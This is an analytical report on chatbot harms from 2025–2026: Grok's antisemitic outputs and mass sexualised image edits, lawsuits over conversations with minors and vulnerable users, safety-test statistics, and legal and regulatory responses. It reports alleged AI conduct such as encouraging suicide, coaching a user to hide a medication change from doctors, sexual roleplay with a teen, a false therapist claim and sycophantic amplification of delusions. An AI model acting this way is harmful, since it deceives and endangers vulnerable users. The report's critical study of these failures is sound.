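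xAI noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., 16 hours after its release. That day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget reported that some of its Nazi references were unprompted. xAI apologised late on 11 July for what it called "horrific behavior".

xAI said it had found the cause partly through ablations, which means removing pieces of a system to see whether the problem goes away. It identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to pick up the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them, and the last asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

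If that is right, Grok probably failed much more often in hateful threads than elsewhere, and a user asking about football may have seen nothing wrong. xAI published no count of the failures, so the overall rate could have been low. The failure was still systematic, because the same lines shaped Grok's replies to everyone and would have led to more hateful replies wherever users posted hateful content.

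An ablation is a good way to find a cause, but xAI did not publish the results, and its explanation is incomplete. The line about political incorrectness that Czopek describes was a recent and deliberate addition, which makes the return of the instructions seem less like a rare accident. Musk also gave a different diagnosis the day after the apology. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

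The two diagnoses are compatible, because training could have given the model a tendency that the instructions then brought out. Czopek also thought both had probably contributed. But the diagnoses imply different things about the repair. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt, so outsiders could check the instructions but not what the model had learned.

### Grok's image edits

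In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and children by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest soared on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

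Grok's account on X called the images of minors "isolated cases" in one of several chatbot-written replies that some headlines presented as apologies. Independent estimates make that description very hard to defend. They come from the Times, the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics.

| Estimate | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
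|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |

All three used AI models to classify the images. The Times reviewed a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100. The shares differ partly because the definitions differ, and CCDH's definition is broad enough to include an innocent beach photograph. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

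Bouchaud found that when users called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% of them were replying to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, so it doesn't measure how many edits lacked consent, but it suggests that people rarely asked for changes to pictures they had posted themselves. Even if half of the sexualised images CCDH reported were harmless, the other half would be about a third of all the images Grok generated.

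The figures for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images that Grok made in those 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put this at one every 41 seconds. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it a good deal. Bouchaud's manual check found only 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing. If the same share held across all 4.6 million images, there would be about 7,000. By either estimate, Grok made thousands of such images, though they were well under 1% of its output.

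Users asked Grok for these edits, so the failures were elicited, but they were also systematic. An ordinary sentence was enough to get an edit, whereas Tay's users had to discover a trick. Grok published the result under the victim's own post.

The jump in volume followed Musk's post and the publicity, so it may show only that more people had learned what Grok would do. X's product choices explain much more than the timing does. X let strangers request edits of a person's photograph without asking that person, and displayed the result to everyone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, goes further and argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but a team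 that small could not have supervised an image tool used by millions.

The effects of X's changes to the product also point to a choice. On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Futurism (2026) noted that paying users could still undress people, and so could anyone using Grok's website. The following week X said it would stop everyone from using Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then left most requests for bikinis unfulfilled but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still made sexual images in private.

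Reuters reporters also ran a reproduction test and found that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to CNA's October article *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### What governments did about the images

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all started investigations by 22 January 2026. The British investigation moved slowly even though the evidence was public. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened its case against X in January, and by mid-October it had gathered its evidence but not reached a provisional view. It was examining how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how X had handled the reports.

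Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, but it negotiated some changes with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. The company blocked the app from producing images of real people in revealing clothes, and later stopped UK users from generating pornography with it.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December. X has been fined only once under the Act so far, before the images appeared. The fine was €120 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

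The EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The same ban covers systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

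This wording may not cover many of the pictures that led to the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, traces the ban to the outrage over Grok and gives the example of a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. A bikini covers the parts of the body that most people would call intimate, and wearing one is not a sexually explicit activity. The Commission's guidelines on the ban might settle whether it covers such pictures, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that they are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

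Enforcement also began weakly. On the ban's first day, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint authorities to enforce it. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule, since the Digital Services Act already obliged X to deal with risks like these. Her argument is strongest for Grok on X. The Act's risk-assessment duties apply to very large platforms, not small undressing websites, so the new ban does add something for those sites if authorities enforce it.

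## Why did conversations with minors and vulnerable users cause such anger?

Grok posted its images in public, so outsiders could count them. The conversations that have angered people most since 2024 took place in private, often over months, and the public learned about many of them only when families sued. Most details of these cases are therefore allegations, some of which the companies dispute.

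### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, and they agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she alleged that a chatbot had engaged Sewell in sexual roleplay and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him to talk to a human. On his last night, he asked the chatbot what would happen if he came "home" to it right then, and it urged him to.

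An invitation to come home is alarming only to someone who has read the earlier messages. A self-harm filter would not normally catch it, and most people would find it harmless if they saw it alone in a screenshot.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion chatbot. He began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents claim that ChatGPT had by then become his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that it gave him information about methods, told him how to hide a failed attempt and offered to draft a note (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025)). Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, also alleges that Adam wanted to leave evidence of his preparations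 so that someone might stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from doing so (Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026)).

Fortune (2025) reported that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted his chats selectively.

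Both sides' numbers can be right. Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may be referrals to a helpline, so the total is not a count of failures. But even a hundred referrals would not make up for one reply that helped a boy prepare to die. The share of acceptable replies is a poor way to judge a chatbot that people confide in, though it is a reasonable way to judge a search engine.

The 377 messages are probably more damaging to OpenAI, because they suggest that it could have noticed the danger. Adam's parents allege that the company automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to stop conversations about self-harm.

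### Meta's written rules

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The document allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

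Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Senator Markey's office accused the company in a letter of leaving the rules in place until Reuters exposed them.

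Reuters did not establish how often Meta's bots had flirted with children, but the frequency would hardly have changed the public reaction, because Meta's staff had agreed to rules that allowed it. Stone's claim that the examples were errors is hard to reconcile with the number of departments that had approved them.

### The cases of 2026

In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies by early September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most concerned ChatGPT. Plaintiffs filed another 30 in a single day, all about one shooting.

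On 10 February, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother, then five children and an educator at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for discussions of violence. It banned the account but did not tell the police because it decided that the case fell short of its threshold for doing so. She then opened a second account. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police but its public relations executives overruled them. OpenAI denies that those executives were involved.

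Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. According to WFTV's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI*, the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Much of the anger was about the decision people had made not to alert the police, and better replies from ChatGPT would not have addressed that anger. Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many similar accounts OpenAI reviews and how many of their owners go on to hurt anyone.

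Other suits involve delusions. In March, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, sued Google over his son's suicide. He claimed that Gemini had guided Jonathan through escalating delusions, including a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). In October, two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had caused their psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

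Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April. His parents say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, until he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. They allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death, although it had been told he was 15. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that his mother blames ChatGPT for never warning her.

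Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February after reducing her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction and advised her to hide it from her doctors. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

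One alleged victim, a 13-year-old in North Carolina called "Emma" in court papers, survived after discussing suicide with Google's Gemini for weeks on a school laptop. Her school had blocked the Gemini app, but she reached the same technology through Google Search. According to NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims*, the school's monitoring software missed the chats but flagged a document she had titled "Funeral". The alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier but passed it on in time for Emma's parents to intervene. Google says it is reviewing the allegations.

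### How these conversations go wrong

Several of the conversations were extremely long. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits Over Its Alleged Role* (2026). A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, the user's words and the model's earlier replies can outweigh the habits it learned in training. Wan's case would fit this pattern, since ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision and only later allegedly produced its own plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*.

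Heavy users would face more risk even if the safeguards never weakened. Wan's parents say she exchanged 10,761 messages with ChatGPT in September 2025. If about 5,000 of those were replies, and one reply in 10,000 was dangerous, she would have had a 39% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply that month. Someone who received 50 replies would have had a 0.5% chance.

Sycophancy makes long conversations worse because a chatbot strengthens a belief by agreeing with it, then agrees with the stronger belief. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for the Raine and Tumbler Ridge families, argues that chatbots validate what mentally ill people tell them and then amplify it. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the above-average ratings that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially harmful conversations with Claude. Repeated reassurance can be dangerous even without flattery, since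 hearing the same worry 158 times would probably make a doctor stop trusting the plan.

Some products encourage attachment by design. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that Character.AI marketed its bots as "AIs that feel alive". PC Gamer describes a cognitively impaired man who died after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a fake address. A persona that claims to be a real woman waiting at an address can do harm without mentioning anything a safety filter would flag.

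Companies also often don't know who uses their products. Character.AI rated its app as unsuitable for children under 13 but did not verify ages. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 children under 13 could open ChatGPT accounts without any check. But ignorance explains only some cases. Mathias's parents say ChatGPT had his age, and OpenAI had already banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker once.

### How many users are in distress?

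OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of distress in a given week. The figures below apply those estimates to ChatGPT's audience at the time, which the Australian Psychological Society put at more than 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
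| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI wrote descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched for matching conversations. It warned that small differences in method can change such low figures a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to find most of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

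If 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. About 480,000 of them would be flagged wrongly, and the system would miss 80,000 people who were in danger. OpenAI did not publish error rates, so the true number could be well above or below its estimate.

These are counts of people in distress, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them well. If it answered 1% of the 1.2 million badly, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after, so nobody outside the company can replace the assumed 1% with a real number.

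### What tests of the chatbots found

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the previous version's 73% failure rate does not apply to ordinary conversations with users who have delusions. Still, that version was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released it with a weakness that the company's later tests exposed.

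Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o did. They agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings, so a competent psychiatrist will accept some replies that a developer counts as failures, and will object to others that the developer considers fine.

Outsiders have reported worse results. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, introduced that August, an "unacceptable risk". Its testers used more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and the chatbot did not offer a hotline, a professional or any other resource in 25% of cases, according to Freedom Bunker's report on Oregon's lawsuit. The sampling error for 200 prompts is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the failure was not rare on prompts like these. But the test measured whether the chatbot offered help,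 which may say little about its other replies, as Adam Raine's case shows.

Emma's parents cite an even lower score for the Gemini model she used. They say KORA, an independent research group, found that the model handled teenagers' mental health crises appropriately only 7% of the time and scored 33% lower on youth safety than its predecessor. The figure became public through the parents, who are suing Google and would naturally choose the most damaging result. The gap between 7% and OpenAI's 91% is so wide that it must partly reflect different models, scenarios and standards. Even so, all these tests found conditional failure rates far too high for a developer to defend as one in a million.

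### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

A transcript can show that a reply was bad, but not what the person would have done without it. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death because he had earlier suicidal thoughts. This doesn't follow, because encouragement may matter most to someone already at risk. Mathias Habib's parents instead point out that their son had no history of mental illness. That is also weak evidence, since teenagers often hide their distress.

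Wan's death has a more direct physical explanation. The medical examiner attributed it to epilepsy, and tests after her death found a low level of her medicine. But people with epilepsy can die suddenly for other reasons, and IBTimes UK notes that the findings do not establish that ChatGPT was responsible.

Lawsuits are an even worse guide to the effect on all users. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users dies by suicide each year, which is roughly the worldwide rate. That would be 80,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. A few dozen lawsuits would be compatible with ChatGPT raising that rate by 1%, which would cause 800 deaths a year, or lowering it by 1%, which would prevent 800.

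The evidence of benefit has a similar gap. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can give people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professionals, and its clinicians' ratings suggest that its replies have improved. Neither is evidence that users are healthier or safer as a result. A suicidal person who talks to a chatbot at night and decides to wait until morning has no reason to sue, and may never tell anyone. Such people could easily outnumber the victims, but a developer that cites them in its defence needs a way to count them.

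A randomised comparison would be more informative. OpenAI already runs A/B tests on new models. With users' consent, it could follow both groups for months and ask about their mental health. Deaths would be too rare to compare in any trial of a practical size, but changes in suicidal thoughts or loneliness might be common enough.

### Why rarity persuades few people here

Anyone who defends a chatbot by saying that it rarely fails is asking people to weigh a few bad outcomes against many good ones. Gemini's pictures could at least conceivably be defended this way, because Google could stop producing them and users could delete them, but no correction helps a child who has died.

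The people harmed also have names, photographs and grieving parents, while anyone the chatbot saved is anonymous. People tend to care more about a known person than about a statistical one, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*. This tendency can lead to bad policy, but it only partly explains the anger. A named case also comes with a transcript that shows the public what the chatbot wrote and what the company could have noticed. Garcia told the Senate that Character.AI had refused to let her see her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets. Such secrecy makes it much harder to believe a company that says failures are rare.

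Children can't meaningfully accept the risk either. Tay's users knew they were provoking a machine, but a 14-year-old who believes a chatbot loves him has not agreed to take part in an experiment. Garcia argued that an adult who sent a child the same sexual messages would be in prison. Her comparison is a serious problem for the idea that AI need only err as rarely as people do, because we don't excuse an adult who grooms one child on the grounds that he treated a thousand others well.

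Many people also suspect that the companies profit from what causes the harm, and people forgive an accident more readily than a risk someone took for money. Gavalas's father alleges that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*). The Raines claim that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which left too little time for safety tests (Los Angeles Times, 2025). These motives are hard to prove. Dependence is not always profitable, because a subscriber who sends hundreds of messages a day pays the same as one who sends ten and costs more to serve. But a company competing for users still has a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave.

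Society accepts some products that occasionally kill people, including many medicines. But drug makers usually have to show that a medicine has a benefit before they can sell it, and doctors warn patients about the risks and report serious reactions. Chatbot companies released their products to hundreds of millions of people without comparable evidence, so the public has little proof of benefit to weigh against the deaths.

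Rarity matters more when choosing a remedy. If OpenAI alerted a relative whenever its system flagged a user, the detector in the earlier example would raise 480,000 false alarms a week, and some teenagers would stop confiding in anyone. The Raine family has asked for a narrower rule that would make ChatGPT end any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm. This would interrupt far fewer people, but some of them would be cut off when a good reply could have helped most.

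## How did companies, courts and legislatures respond to harm to minors and vulnerable users?

Most of the measures companies introduced depend on knowing which users are children. In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). OpenAI let teenagers keep using ChatGPT but gave their parents some control. Parents who link their account to their child's can close the app at set hours, and OpenAI alerts them if it flags a dangerous conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI added to these controls and launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters and settings for users it believes are aged 13 to 17.

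### Do the safeguards work?

A child who passes for an adult escapes both companies' measures. OpenAI tries to identify such children with a model that predicts a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young adolescents on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they discussed middle-school homework and told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched an account to teen mode. A week may be too short to establish a pattern of use, but OpenAI's system didn't need one to identify users who said they were 13.

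The testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and used the teen accounts to write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the group did not say how many, so it is hard to tell how many of the missing alerts the delay explains.

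Testers using an older account sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. One alert may be enough for a parent, so the other 539 prompts were not necessarily failures, but three days is far too long. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI employees review flagged messages before notifying parents and aim to do so within an hour. After the August launch, two alerts on another account arrived within the hour.

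Alerts also can't help families who never link their accounts. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues, based on experience with social media, that parental controls do little for most families, who often find them confusing or never set them up. If a fifth of teenagers had linked accounts and the alerts caught half of their crises, parents would learn of one teenage crisis in ten.

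ChatGPT's replies were better than its alerts, and the group's clinical reviewers judged much of its advice to teenagers in crisis sound. Among replies to the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, 77% included one before the launch and 74% afterwards, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The share naming a hotline fell more clearly, from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The group acknowledged that a change in the underlying model might explain such differences.

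The director of the group's Youth AI Safety Institute wants crisis referrals "in 100% of the cases", according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). No test could confirm that a chatbot meets this standard, and a developer trying to meet it would probably make the chatbot refer almost everyone. ChatGPT already offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought didn't need them. Teenagers may stop reading a hotline number that appears in every reply.

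The institute's own threshold for the gravest harms is 95%, which is more realistic but still permits many failures. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If ChatGPT responded properly to 95% of them, it would fail about 60,000 people each week.

OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. It reported that two versions of GPT-5 failed 23% and 9% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. If a router moved 80% of such conversations from the worse version to the better one, the combined failure rate would be about 12% (0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 23%). The real gain could be smaller, because the router would probably miss the subtle conversations that models handle worst.

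### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

Families who sue usually claim that the chatbot is a defective product, partly because US product-liability law can make a company pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless. In Megan Garcia's case, the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that the First Amendment protected its messages. Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed in 2025. According to a Moody's analysis for insurers, she tied the product claims to alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than to the ideas the chatbot expressed.

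The free-speech group FIRE argued that the law must protect AI output as it protects expression created with any other tool, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. Conway's ruling did not finally resolve that question, because she had to decide only whether the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before a jury heard them.

Internet companies facing such suits often invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. This defence suits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. It has also weakened for social media. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge found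 substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on Instagram. Instagram's features exist apart from the posts they display, but a chatbot's flattery exists only in the words it writes. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a jury would find it much harder to decide whether the chatbot's invitation to Sewell Setzer to come "home" was a design defect or content.

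Bowen Wan's parents are suing OpenAI over their daughter's death and blame ChatGPT's design. They cite OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, which doesn't let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. Their complaint argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have set a stricter rule, but it doesn't show that such a rule would do more good than harm. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and a ban on medication advice might stop it from telling someone not to skip a dose.

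In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, in response to suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In the Raine case, it blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Microsoft similarly blamed users for Tay, but those users were trying to embarrass the company, whereas a suicidal teenager who gets around a safeguard is one of the people it is meant to protect.

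### Where the cases stand

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The families' lawyers praised Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The settlements spared the families a trial but produced no verdict to guide other courts.

The suits against OpenAI are still going. The California Superior Court's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought twelve of them together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that describes eight of the twelve. Five of those concerned deaths, and three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom parental controls and bans for minors would not have protected.

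*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. A claim about marketing depends heavily on what the company promised. A developer that openly published its failure rates would be harder to accuse of deception, but it would also give plaintiffs some of their best evidence.

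Courts have not yet resolved the Florida State shooting cases either. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is trying to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) also describes revenue problems and the departure of the founders and dozens of staff in 2024, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the bankruptcy.

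Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology (TheWrap, 2026, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*). State attorneys general oppose the deal, claiming that Disney secured it before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). On 3 December they asked that a hearing on two sales worth $44.7 million in total be delayed by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

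### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

The lawsuits over suicides mostly concern what a chatbot wrote. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting without telling the police, which led people to ask what a company should do with what it knows about a user. In his apology to the town in April 2026, Altman promised to work with governments to prevent a repetition. An editorial in the Canadian newspaper The Equity was unimpressed and called it "a joke" to urge companies to do more and demand apologies afterwards.

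If companies have a duty to report dangerous users, OpenAI could be at fault even if ChatGPT answered every message well. In the first of the Florida State suits, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known would be weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had reviewed the account and found it alarming enough to ban.

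A duty to report needs a threshold, and any threshold will produce errors. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for discussing violence, and two of the account holders later attack someone. If it reports them all, the police get 5,000 names for every attacker. If it reports only the 100 that look worst, the police can investigate properly, but the reports may not include either attacker. Still, a company that bans someone could at least check whether they come back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

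Deciding which users to act against is easier when a potential victim comes forward, because nobody has to pick one person out of thousands of flagged users. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI, which had already suspended his account, to keep it locked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

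### What the laws and proposals demand

No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Other proposals and the state laws already in force vary a lot in how much failure they allow.

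| Rule or proposal | Main requirements | Does it tolerate some failures? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A protocol for suicidal users of companion chatbots; break reminders for known minors every three hours | Yes, if the operator has a proper protocol and takes reasonable measures |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help; regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Yes, on similar grounds |
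| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened September 2025 | Seven companies must explain how they test and monitor their chatbots | It sets no standard |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025 | Age verification; no AI companions for minors | No, since minors should have no access |
| Duty of care (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Reasonable precautions; published safety tests | Yes, if the company took reasonable care |
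| Manitoba's ban, announced April 2026 (The Equity) | No social media or AI chatbots for young people | No, since young people should have no access |

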